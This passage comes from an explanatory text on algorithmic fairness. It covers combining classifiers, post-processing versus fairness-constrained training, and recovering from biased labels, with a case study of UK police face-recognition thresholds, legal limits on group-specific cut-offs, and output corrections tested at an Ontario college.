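These calculations use the filter's accuracy on the cases that reach it, which may differ from its accuracy on everybody. Suppose the agency tests the model and the filter separately, and each wrongly flags 80 of the 800 honest applicants in each group. The agency then investigates only people whom both flag. In group A the two sets of errors are unrelated, so both flag only about eight honest people. In group B the model and the filter both rely on monthly payslips and misjudge the same irregular earners, so both flag 40 honest people. The combined false positive rate is about 1% in group A and 5% in group B, even though the model and the filter each have equal rates for the two groups when tested alone.

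Dwork and Ilvento show that this can happen even when a system uses the same classifier twice. In one of their examples, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance. In group A, half the people are certain to be accepted and the other half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If these people are students applying to two colleges that use the classifier independently, 93.75% of group B and 87.5% of group A get into at least one. If they needed both acceptances, group A would do better, with 62.5% succeeding compared with 56.25% of group B.

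The same problem arises under a stricter definition of fairness, which requires that similar individuals have similar chances. Dwork and Ilvento prove that classifiers can each meet this requirement but violate it when combined, even if everyone applies to the same colleges.

Systems can also interact when they compete. Suppose an employer and a seller of household goods bid for the same advertising space, and the seller bids most for new mothers. Women then see fewer job adverts than men, even if the employer bids equally for both. The employer could correct this by bidding more for all women, but the extra adverts may go mostly to women without young children, because the seller still outbids the employer for new mothers. Men and women would then see job adverts at equal rates, but new mothers would still be excluded, and the employer may not know which women are mothers.

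Dwork and Ilvento also describe ways to combine fair classifiers safely. In the advertising case, the platform can choose an advertiser at random and then run only that advertiser's classifier. This preserves fairness for each advertiser, but the platform shows fewer adverts.

### Layers that read the original case

If two people in the same group have the same score, a layer that receives only a decision or a score cannot treat them differently except by chance, but a layer that reads their applications can distinguish between them.

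In the last row of the opening table, 50 of group B's flags are for people with irregular earnings, and 40 of those are wrongful. These people's scores may look no different from those of other flagged applicants. But if investigators carefully check a new sample of cases, a layer can learn from the results that the model tends to flag irregular earners wrongly. The layer can then cancel those 50 flags, removing 40 wrongful ones and only ten correct ones.

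Such a layer is in effect a second classifier. It can raise group B's ROC curve because it uses information that the model left out or handled wrongly. The new labels matter as much as the extra input, since a layer trained on the same distorted records as the model will probably repeat its errors. Multiaccuracy, a method for correcting a supplier's model, uses new labels to find where the model's errors are concentrated.

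The layer can also sit in front of the model and alter the input. Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, compare such a layer with one that receives only the model's decision and the person's group. They prove that altering the input can reproduce anything the other layer does if there is one input that the model always accepts and another that it always rejects, because the layer in front can submit whichever of the two produces the required result. Under mild further conditions, it can achieve both fewer errors and less disparity than the other layer because it has access to the person's features. In the extreme case, the layer in front makes the whole decision and the original model only passes it on.

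### Correcting afterwards or training for equal error rates

Developers who can retrain a model must choose between building equal error rates into the training and correcting the outputs afterwards. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is the best possible estimate of each person's probability of the outcome, given all the features and the group, no method can produce a more accurate classifier with equalised odds than correcting that score. If the score is close to this ideal, the corrected classifier is close to the best one.

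Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show how badly correction can perform when the model falls short of the ideal. In one of their examples, put in terms of loans, half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome in 95% of cases, because 95% of repayers are in group A and 95% of defaulters are in group B. Credit history matches the outcome in 90% of cases in both groups.

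The most accurate yes-or-no classifier approves loans for everyone in group A and nobody in group B. It ignores credit history and is right 95% of the time. A layer that receives only this decision and the applicant's group cannot distinguish between members of the same group. It can equalise the error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, which reduces accuracy to 50%. Training for equalised odds from the start would have produced a classifier that uses only credit history and is right 90% of the time.

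A score would have saved the correction. In this example the true probabilities of repayment are:

| | Good credit history | Bad credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 99% | 68% |
| Group B | 32% | 1% |

With a threshold of 80% for group A and 20% for group B, the lender would accept exactly the people with a good credit history. The model discarded the information needed to apply these thresholds when it reduced the probabilities to a yes or no.

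But a model's scores don't always contain enough information to correct its bias. In another example, Woodworth and colleagues allow only very simple models, such as those that use just one feature. The best of these uses group membership, so its score doesn't reflect credit history and no threshold can help. Real models also have limits on their complexity and learn from limited data. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend training the model to have nearly equal error rates, then correcting the remaining difference using data held back from training. They also prove that finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable in general, so developers must settle for an approximation.

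Tang and Zhang similarly show that the best classifier trained for equalised odds on all the features is at least as accurate as one corrected afterwards, and sometimes more accurate. This compares the best possible result of each approach, which training methods may not find. The loan example is also extreme, because group membership almost determines the outcome. Cruz and Hardt have tested on real data how much developers lose in practice by correcting afterwards.

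### Recovering the right classifier from biased records

All these results assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Blum and Stangl proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) that when the recorded outcomes are wrong, a fairness requirement can make a model more accurate as well as more equal.

Suppose a lender's past staff turned away most of the reliable borrowers from group B, so the records contain only a tenth of them. Suppose also that the best classifier would accept 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, and that 90% of those accepted from each group would repay.

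| | Would repay | Would default | Repayments on record | Defaults on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 | 80 | 720 | 80 |
| Group B | 180 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

Ordinary training will reject the people from group B, because their records show more defaults than repayments. If the model must have the same true positive rate in both groups, which here means accepting the same share of those who repay, it can no longer accept the people from group A and reject those from group B. Accepting all of them matches 738 recorded outcomes and contradicts 100. Group A's sound records therefore outweigh the damage to group B's, and the model accepts both groups.

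The requirement still works on damaged records because the repayers who remain in them are a random sample. A classifier that accepts 80% of the recorded repayers in group B will accept about 80% of all repayers in the group. The same is true if the lender recorded some repayments as defaults at random. But the recorded false positive rate is then wrong, as in the earlier example of uneven checking, so equalising only the true positive rate is safer.

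The method has limits. Let *r* be group B's share of the population, *d* the share of people in each group whose outcome contradicts the best classifier, and *b* the share of B's repayers who remain in the records. If the data are otherwise sound, recovery requires that

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*d*) + *r*((1 − *d*)*b* − *d*) > 0.

The first term measures how strongly group A's records favour accepting these people, and the second does the same for group B. In the example, *r* is 0.2 and both *d* and *b* are 0.1, so the result is 0.638. If the groups were equally large and *d* were 0.4, the result would be −0.07, and the model would do better on the records by rejecting the good applicants in both groups. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) shows that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting,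 and extends the result to less regular kinds of error.

Their proof also shows why a layer can sometimes achieve this recovery without retraining. The missing records lower group B's scores but keep them in the right order. In the example, the good applicants in group B score about 47% instead of 90%, so a threshold of 40% for that group would accept them. A layer that received only the decisions could not pick out these applicants, because the model rejected everyone in group B.

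The theorem assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested it on simulated data with three features and a minority group making up 20% of the population. They deleted varying shares of the minority's positive cases from the training data, trained a seven-parameter model for equalised odds, and measured how often its decisions matched those of the best classifier.

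| Training examples | Average agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's positive cases missing, the model agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of minority cases. Even with 3,000 examples, ordinary training did better when no more than a fifth of the minority's positive cases were missing. Group-specific thresholds applied after training performed much like training for equalised odds. Two in five labels in the simulation contradicted the best classifier, so fewer examples would probably be enough with cleaner data.

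Akpinar and colleagues also found that the method failed when the groups' true base rates differed. In that case, the best classifier has unequal error rates, so requiring equal error rates rules it out. A lender cannot use the biased records alone to check whether the true base rates differ, because the missing cases also distort the base rates in those records.

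## Adjusting the decision threshold

An organisation that can see a classifier's scores can change the classifier's decisions by moving the threshold, without changing the model. The result depends on the quality of the scores, the data used to choose the threshold, and how many missed cases the organisation will tolerate.

### Choosing a threshold

The welfare agency first needs cases that the model was not trained on, with reliable outcomes and a record of each person's group. It splits them at random into validation data, to choose the threshold, and test data, to check that choice. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) used 60% of their data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

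Next, the agency sets a target. Suppose it decides to catch as many mistaken applications as it can while wrongly flagging at most 10% of honest applicants in each group. A computer then counts how many honest and mistaken applicants in each group score above each possible threshold. In this invented example, the agency currently uses a threshold of 0.5, and each group again has 800 honest and 200 mistaken applicants.

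| Threshold | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15% | 70% | 22% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 48% | 10% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 33% | 5% | 52% |

If everyone must have the same threshold, the agency has to raise it to 0.6, and it then misses 164 mistakes. With group-specific thresholds, it can keep 0.5 for group A and use 0.6 for group B, as in the first section. This meets the target and misses only 140 mistakes. The common threshold spares 32 more honest people in group A from investigation, but an honest applicant from group B is still 1.7 times as likely to be investigated as one from group A.

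Raising a threshold shared by all groups can make a disparity look smaller without making the treatment more even. As the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the gap in false positive rates falls from 7 points to 2, but the ratio between those rates rises from about 1.5 to 1.7. The gap in true positive rates barely changes.

If the target is equalised odds, the computer has to consider both rates at once. With two groups and 100 possible thresholds for each, it can try all 10,000 pairs. Four groups would give 100 million combinations, so Cruz and Hardt use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution within a set of limits. Their method also lets the user allow some slack. In the table, thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B satisfy equalised odds with a slack of 10 points, because the true positive rates are 60% and 70%. To remove the last 10 points, the agency would have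 to make some of group B's decisions at random. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, a slack of 5 points is enough to avoid random decisions.

Finally, the agency applies the chosen thresholds to the test data. This check matters most for small groups. If the validation data contain only 40 honest women from group B, a 10% threshold depends on the four or five with the highest scores, and a different 40 women could have produced a very different threshold. If the thresholds fail the check and the agency chooses new ones, it needs new test data, because the old data have influenced the choice. It should also repeat the procedure when the model or the mix of applicants changes.

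Group-specific thresholds also require the agency to know each new applicant's group, which can be impractical or illegal.

### A test of the British police's face search

British police use face recognition to identify people in photographs from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells. They search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million images taken in custody. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system.

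The algorithm, made by Cognitec, scores each stored photo by its similarity to the searched photo and returns the best matches above a threshold. If the person in the searched photo is in the database, the search should return that person. If not, any face it returns is a false match, and the innocent person whose custody photo comes up may become a suspect. The falsely matched person usually belongs to the same ethnic group and sex as the person in the searched photo.

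The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the test and reported it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It recruited 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets and photographed them in several ways, including custody-style portraits and selfies. It searched these photos against about 180,000 custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photo of the same person, and in 3,914 it did not.

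The table shows the share of searches that returned a false match when no true match was present, and the share that found the true match when there was one.

| Group | False matches at 0.8 | at 0.85 | at 0.9 | Correct matches at 0.8 | at 0.85 | at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
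| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm finds the right person almost equally often in every group, but its false match rates differ between groups. A search for a Black woman who is not in the database returns somebody else about one time in ten. At 0.9 there are no false matches, but the algorithm fails to find 13% of Black people who are in the database, compared with 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

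The gap moves because the algorithm has two weaknesses. It gives higher similarity scores to photos of different Black women than to photos of different white women, so more wrong pairs pass a threshold of 0.8, though none reaches 0.9. It also tends to give lower scores to two photos of the same Black man than to two photos of the same Asian or white man, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes more correct pairs. Among Black people, most errors therefore involve women at 0.8 and men at 0.9, although the difference between Black men and women in correct matches at 0.9 is narrowly short of statistical significance in the laboratory's test.

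The two errors also harm different people. A false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. A miss doesn't directly harm the suspect, but it may leave a victim's case unsolved. Someone who mainly wants to protect innocent people could reasonably consider the 0.9 threshold a repair, even though the algorithm still works less well for Black people.

On these photos, 0.85 looks like the best of the three settings. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cuts false matches from 2.7% to 0.2% of searches for people who are not in the database, and reduces correct matches only from 99.0% to 97.4%. Black and white people have almost the same rate of correct matches. The remaining differences in false matches are too small for the laboratory to assess their significance.

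Lower thresholds produce many more false matches. At 0.7, 51% of searches for Black people who are not in the database return a false match, compared with 11.6% for white people. The gap in percentage points is far larger than at 0.8, but the ratio is only about 4, compared with over 100 at 0.8. The groups clearly differ at 0.8, but the size of that ratio is very uncertain. The standard error for white people is as large as the rate itself, as it would be with a single false match. The rate for Black women comes from 60 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%.

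Who ends up under suspicion also depends on whose photos police search for. The laboratory calculated what would happen at a threshold of 0.7 if police searched for people in proportion to recent arrests. Asian men account for about 7% of those arrests but would make up 27% of the people wrongly returned as the best match. White men account for 69% of the arrests and would make up 29% of the people wrongly returned.

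The same results can show what group-specific thresholds might add. Suppose police used 0.8 for white people and Black men, and 0.85 for Asian people and Black women. Correct matches would range from 98.0% to 99.2% across these four groups, compared with 95.3% to 99.2% with a threshold of 0.85 for everyone. The highest rate of false matches would stay at 1.2%. This calculation is optimistic because it chooses and tests the thresholds on the same data. Police would also have to guess an unknown person's sex and ethnicity from a photo, and they would apply the wrong threshold if they guessed wrong.

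### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office had draft findings of possible bias in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the problem that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, according to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The NPCC's documents describe the change as significantly reducing the effect of bias by race, age and gender.

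But the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them little of use, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

The case for the reversal depends on what the lost results contained. Out of every 100 searches, about 42 that used to return at least one face now returned none. The higher threshold saved officers a lot of wasted work if most of those searches had produced only wrong faces, but it left more crimes unsolved if many had included the right person. The two percentages are compatible with either explanation. The NPCC could have found out which was true by checking a sample of the lost results against the outcomes of the investigations.

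The laboratory's test cannot show how a higher threshold would perform in police searches. Even raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only 7 points, but the test photos were mostly clear and well posed. Police often search with poor images from security cameras, on which genuine matches may score much lower, so a higher threshold could discard many of them. The real database is also about 100 times larger, so each search has many more chances to produce a false match.

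The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, so it is unclear where the raised and restored settings fall in the laboratory's table. The Home Office says that at the police setting, the algorithm found the true match in over 99% of searches where there was one. In the laboratory's results, the overall rate of correct matches is below 99% at thresholds of 0.85 and above. If the Home Office's figure comes from the same measurements, police were using a threshold below 0.85, where false matches differ widely between groups.

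Later figures also suggest a permissive threshold. CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that police inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56% before the change, although the two counts may define a match differently.

One chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC. In *Police*, another written answer to Parliament, Jones (2026) describes this as balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office relies on officers' visual checks to catch false matches. Outsiders can't easily judge the balance without knowing the threshold. Even the data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial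 recognition technology report* (2025).

It would have been better to test several thresholds on real police searches before changing the setting for everyone. An intermediate threshold might have removed most of the disparity while keeping many of the leads, as a threshold of 0.85 did in the laboratory.

### Replacing the algorithm

The Home Office decided to buy a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same 401 people and nearly the same set of custody images.

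Idemia's scores use a different scale. Two photos of the same person always scored at least 3,981, and when the person was not in the database, the highest score was 3,051. Any threshold between these values therefore finds every true match and returns no false ones, for all groups. With the old algorithm, the two sets of scores overlapped, so every threshold either missed some true matches or returned some false ones.

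The disparity returns when the threshold lies outside this range. With a threshold of 7,727, the new algorithm finds 95.3% of Black men who are in the database and 90.2% of Black women. With a low threshold it produces false matches, but distributes them much more evenly than the old algorithm did at a similar overall rate:

| Algorithm and threshold | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
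| Cognitec, 0.8 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

The laboratory did not find the differences at 2,212 statistically significant. Since the overall rates are close, most of the improvement must come from the new model, not a stricter setting.

The laboratory had already seen a threshold hide a disparity when it tested an algorithm made by NEC that London's police use on live video. ID Tech Wire reports that the algorithm made no false matches at a threshold of 0.64, but that a racial imbalance appeared at 0.58 and below.

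Idemia's perfect result may not hold in police work. Poor images would probably lower the scores of genuine matches, and a database of 19 million faces would contain more strangers who look alike. Either effect could close the gap between 3,051 and 3,981. Police would then have to choose between false matches and misses again, though the trade-off would probably be better than with the old algorithm.

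The police could also repeat the earlier reversal. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended settings will be based on the laboratory's evidence and other sources and that the system will be monitored in use, but it leaves later changes to the police.

A less drastic upgrade may have been available in a newer version of the same software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated its software several times since. Whether a newer version would have narrowed the gap on the laboratory's photos is unknown.

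In March 2026, Jones told Parliament that police would test the Idemia system "in the coming months" and evaluate it before deciding on a wider rollout. In November, police inspectors published a report on these searches. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), they found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users had searched with blurred photos or photos containing several faces.

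The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (4 November 2026) proposes a law on face recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. That body could require police to publish their thresholds and the error rates for each group, which would make it much harder to quietly reverse a threshold change.

### Comparing thresholds with fairness training

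Cruz and Hardt make a strong case that adjusting thresholds works at least as well as training a model to be fair. This is consistent with the police case, which might suggest that thresholds are a poor substitute for a better model, because a model trained to be fair is not necessarily a better model.

Researchers have proposed many ways to train models with more equal error rates, and they often report that these methods outperform group-specific thresholds. Cruz and Hardt identify two flaws in these comparisons. Many training methods leave some disparity, while researchers usually set the thresholds to remove it completely, which reduces accuracy more. The methods also start from different models, so a new method can appear better because its underlying model is more accurate.

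Cruz and Hardt compare models on equal terms by using a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained for fairness and choose group-specific thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring any disparity. This shows how good the model's scores are without the fairness requirement.

The main experiments used American census survey data on five tasks, such as predicting a person's income or employment, and compared four racial groups. For each task, Cruz and Hardt:

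1. trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 methods, including ordinary training, methods that alter the data and methods that add fairness requirements to the training;
2. unprocessed all of them on validation data and selected the single most accurate one;
3. chose group-specific thresholds for that model at each permitted level of disparity, in steps of one percentage point;
4. compared the results on test data with all 1,000 models as originally trained.

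They measured disparity as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

On every task and at every level of disparity, the one selected model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the other models, within the 95% confidence intervals. Further experiments compared only two racial groups or used other data, including a survey of medical spending. In total, Cruz and Hardt trained more than 11,000 models for 11 evaluations on six datasets, and the result was the same in every evaluation.

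This evidence is unusually broad, but it concerns only the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates. Reducing the disparity can still make a model less accurate. Fairness training may also still be useful. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with one of the fairness methods, and Cruz and Hardt applied their thresholds to that model. They suggest that such a method helps when it produces more accurate scores, to which thresholds can then be applied.

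The data also suited thresholds. The census datasets contain between 600,000 and 2.3 million people, which is plenty for choosing a threshold for each group. They are all tables of features such as age and education. Common methods probably produce scores close to the true probabilities on such data, and if so, the theorem of Hardt and colleagues implies that correcting the scores is close to optimal. The counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues, in which a model discards information that a fair classifier would need, did not arise in these datasets. They might arise with images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. Cruz and Hardt also treated the recorded outcomes as correct, so their experiments do not show that thresholds can repair biased labels.

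Cruz and Hardt advise taking the best available model and then choosing group-specific thresholds. This can be much faster than fairness training, since one of the leading training methods took about ten times as long as ordinary training. The advice also fits the police case. No threshold could make the old algorithm's scores as informative as Idemia's, so police had the most to gain from buying a better algorithm and then choosing the threshold carefully.

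### Legal limits on group-specific thresholds

The advice conflicts with the law when the groups are defined by race or sex. In American hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Congress was responding to a practice called race-norming. During the 1980s, many state employment offices reported an applicant's result on a general aptitude test as a percentile within the applicant's racial group. A Black and a white applicant could receive the same reported result for different raw scores. Race-norming therefore has the same effect as a group-specific threshold.

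The ban applies even if separate thresholds would make the error rates more equal. An employer may still choose one threshold for everybody or, before using a test, look for a different one with a smaller disparity. The Act does not define an employment-related test, so it is arguable whether the ban covers scores that a model computes from a résumé or a video interview. An employer who assumed it does not would be taking a considerable risk.

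Employers also now face less federal pressure to narrow such gaps. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. The order did not repeal those rules or relax the ban on separate cut-offs.

Different laws govern other American decisions, and courts have sometimes allowed a model to use group membership. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted that COMPAS could use a defendant's sex because this made its predictions more accurate. That supports using sex when the same score corresponds to different risks for men and women, but it doesn't justify choosing thresholds simply to equalise error rates.

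In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Its list of sensitive data does not include sex or age.

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds an exception for correcting bias. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess benefit claims, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with others, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

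In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems outside the high-risk category. It also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The 2024 version may now be out of date, so organisations planning to rely on the exception should check the amended text and the dates it takes effect.

The exception in the 2024 Act suits a single threshold better than group-specific ones, because it concerns the data used to train, validate and test a system. A supplier could use it to measure error rates by ethnicity, then choose one threshold for everyone and delete the sensitive data. Group-specific thresholds would require the employer or agency to know every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system is in use. The exception does not clearly allow that, so the organisation would probably need another legal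 basis, such as each applicant's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis when people may feel that they would lose a job or a benefit by refusing.

Permission to use the data also does not settle whether separate thresholds for each group are lawful. EU equality law generally forbids treating one person less favourably than another because of ethnic origin. The exceptions are narrow, though they include some measures to compensate for disadvantage. An applicant whom the agency flags under one group's threshold but would have cleared under another's has obvious grounds to complain of unequal treatment.

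The agency could reply that the same score indicates a different real risk in each group, so separate thresholds treat people with the same real risk alike. European judges have been wary of statistical arguments of this kind. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers use risk statistics to charge men and women different premiums.

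## Correcting a supplier's model from its outputs

Many organisations buy a classifier that they cannot inspect, retrain or easily replace. The supplier does not share the features, training data or learning procedure, and the buyer receives only a score or a decision for each person. The buyer can still adjust those outputs using its own records of people's groups and outcomes. The methods range from rules for borderline cases to a second model trained to predict the first one's errors.

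### A closed model at a Canadian college

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six corrections with data from a public college in Ontario. The college uses a classifier as an early warning system. It predicts whether new students will complete their programme, and advisers contact those it flags as at risk. The college bought software that selects and builds the model automatically, so its staff see little of how the model works.

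The researchers could not run the corrections on the college's own model, so they trained a replica of the same general type. They split 168,550 records of first-semester students, using half to train the replica, a quarter to recalibrate its scores and set up the corrections, and the remaining 42,138 to test the results. After training, they treated the replica as closed and applied the corrections without inspecting or retraining it.

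In this study, "positive" means that the model predicts a student will succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom the advisers never contact, and the false positive rate is the share of struggling students missed this way. The true positive rate is the share of successful students whom the model does not flag. The advisers spend time on the rest.

### Recalibrating each group

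Before applying any other correction, a buyer can make the scores mean the same thing in every group:

1. Take past cases with known outcomes and separate them by group.
2. Within each group, work out what share of people at each score succeeded.
3. Replace each new person's score with the share for that score and group.

For example, if 80% of domestic students and 90% of international students with a score of 0.7 succeeded, the score becomes 0.8 for domestic students and 0.9 for international students. This is a good first step because, as *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) shows, if the scores are calibrated in each group, the paper's correction method gives the most accurate fair classifier that anyone can derive from them.

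At the college, though, error rates remained unequal after McConvey's team recalibrated the scores of domestic and international students separately. The share of struggling students the model missed rose from 37.4% to 43.8% among domestic students and from 41.3% to 56.3% among international students, widening the gap from 3.9 to 12.5 percentage points. The published rates imply that about 66% of domestic and 84% of international students succeeded. Calibrated scores are higher on average in a group where more people succeed, so more of its struggling students tend to score above the threshold and be missed.

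### Relabelling and the choice of whom to favour

One of the six corrections changes only borderline cases. For students with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, it predicts success for those in the disadvantaged group and failure for the others. These are the model's least certain predictions, so changing them should reduce accuracy least.

Another correction uses a stand-in model, which the buyer trains on its own records. The stand-in predicts each student's result twice, once with the student's real group and once with a different group. If the two predictions differ greatly and the student belongs to the disadvantaged group, the stand-in's prediction with the different group can replace the original prediction.

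Both corrections require someone to decide which group is disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues chose the smallest group, which for residency meant international students. But the model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students, compared with 75.6% of domestic students, and both corrections widened this difference.

The stand-in method did the most damage. It removed 706 international students from the advisers' list, which raised the group's false positive rate from 56.3% to 77.3%. The published rates imply that about 580 of the 706 were struggling. The method cancelled nearly half of the group's correct flags and nearly half of its wrongful ones, so it did no better than cancelling the group's flags at random.

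The researchers then reran both corrections, this time treating the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Relabelling now favoured domestic students, and the gap in predicted success fell from 16 to 9 points. The model missed more struggling domestic students than before (49.9%) but fewer international ones (46.2%). The stand-in method changed no predictions because its rules worked only for a minority group.

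Neither definition establishes who is disadvantaged. Both corrections treat a prediction of success as favourable, which makes sense if being flagged mainly brings stigma. If a flag brings useful help, struggling international students were worse off from the start, because the model missed more of them. On that view, relabelling worked better the second time because it flagged more international students.

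The college could detect this misdirected correction by comparing each group's results before and after the change, using only the predictions and its own records. McConvey and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they argue that buyers of closed models cannot detect misdirected corrections.

### Flipping decisions and forcing equal rates

A third correction gives each decision a bias score, which combines an estimate of the person's group with how close the case is to the threshold. The buyer tries 100 cut-offs, each time reversing every decision with a bias score above the cut-off. It then keeps the most accurate result that holds the gap between groups within a set limit, here 5 points.

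For gender, this correction made the true positive rates almost equal, at 99.8% for women and 99.5% for men. But it did so by predicting success for about 4,800 more students. The published rates imply that about 3,400 of these students were struggling. The share of struggling students the model missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men.

The gap that broke the limit probably involved students of unknown gender, of whom there were only 42 in the test data. Women's and men's true positive rates were already within 5 points of each other, so if they had been the only groups, changing nothing would have been the most accurate choice.

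A fourth correction equalizes positive rates by giving each group its own threshold, set so that about half the group is above it. Among students under 25, the true positive rate fell from 93.8% to 63.1%, so the system would flag more than a third of those who were going to succeed. It would also miss 12.1% of struggling students in this age group, down from 43.0%. But at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

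The researchers chose the 50% target themselves. A target of 80% would flag only 20% of each group, within the 8–25% they consider manageable. It would still not account for the difference in actual success rates between domestic and international students.

The last two corrections, a retuned threshold for everyone and a small extra model for each group, had little effect. These are the results of all six for residency:

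| Correction | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recalibrated scores) | 43.8% | 56.3% | – |
| One retuned threshold | 49.9% | 56.4% | 942 |
| Extra model for each group | 43.8% | 56.3% | 0 |
| Relabelling borderline cases | 38.4% | 58.2% | 1,141 |
| Flipping high bias scores | 43.8% | 55.1% | 76 |
| Stand-in model | 43.8% | 77.3% | 706 |
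| Equal positive rates | 16.4% | 8.7% | 15,485 |

### Fairness theatre and the limits of the replica

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that make the figures on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors people experience stay the same or get worse. They don't mean deliberate deception. The clearest example is the flipping method for gender, where a dashboard with only true positive rates would show near-perfect equality even though advisers no longer identified thousands of struggling students.

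The exact figures may not apply to any real supplier's model. The researchers could not check whether the replica's predictions matched those of the college's system. They also added synthetic examples to balance the replica's training data, which a supplier might not do, so the corrections could work even less well in practice. The recorded outcomes are also flawed because they count students who transferred as unsuccessful and reflect help the college had already given some students.

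The results are also weak evidence against output correction in general, because the researchers wrote their own versions of the six methods and their choices caused some of the worst results. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) reports much better results with a method that needs only scores, group labels and a set of cases with known outcomes. The method uses partly random group-specific thresholds, like those described earlier, and sets them to meet the fairness limits while changing few decisions. On the COMPAS data and American census data, it approximately satisfied equal positive rates, equalised odds and equally reliable positive predictions simultaneously.

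### When a correction is worth applying

Narla tested whether the size of the initial gap predicts if a correction will help. Narla applied group-specific thresholds, chosen to equalise positive rates, to 21 models in eight evaluations. The evaluations covered reoffending, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, healthcare and school results, and two of them used the same law school data.

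| Initial gap in positive rates | Models | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 to 9 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

If the law school data count only once, thresholds helped in 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 cases with large gaps, depending on which law school evaluation is left out. But the failures in the other five cases all appear to be measurement problems. In four of them, tiny groups produced the extreme rates, as in the earlier COMPAS example, and the gap narrowed once Narla left those groups out.

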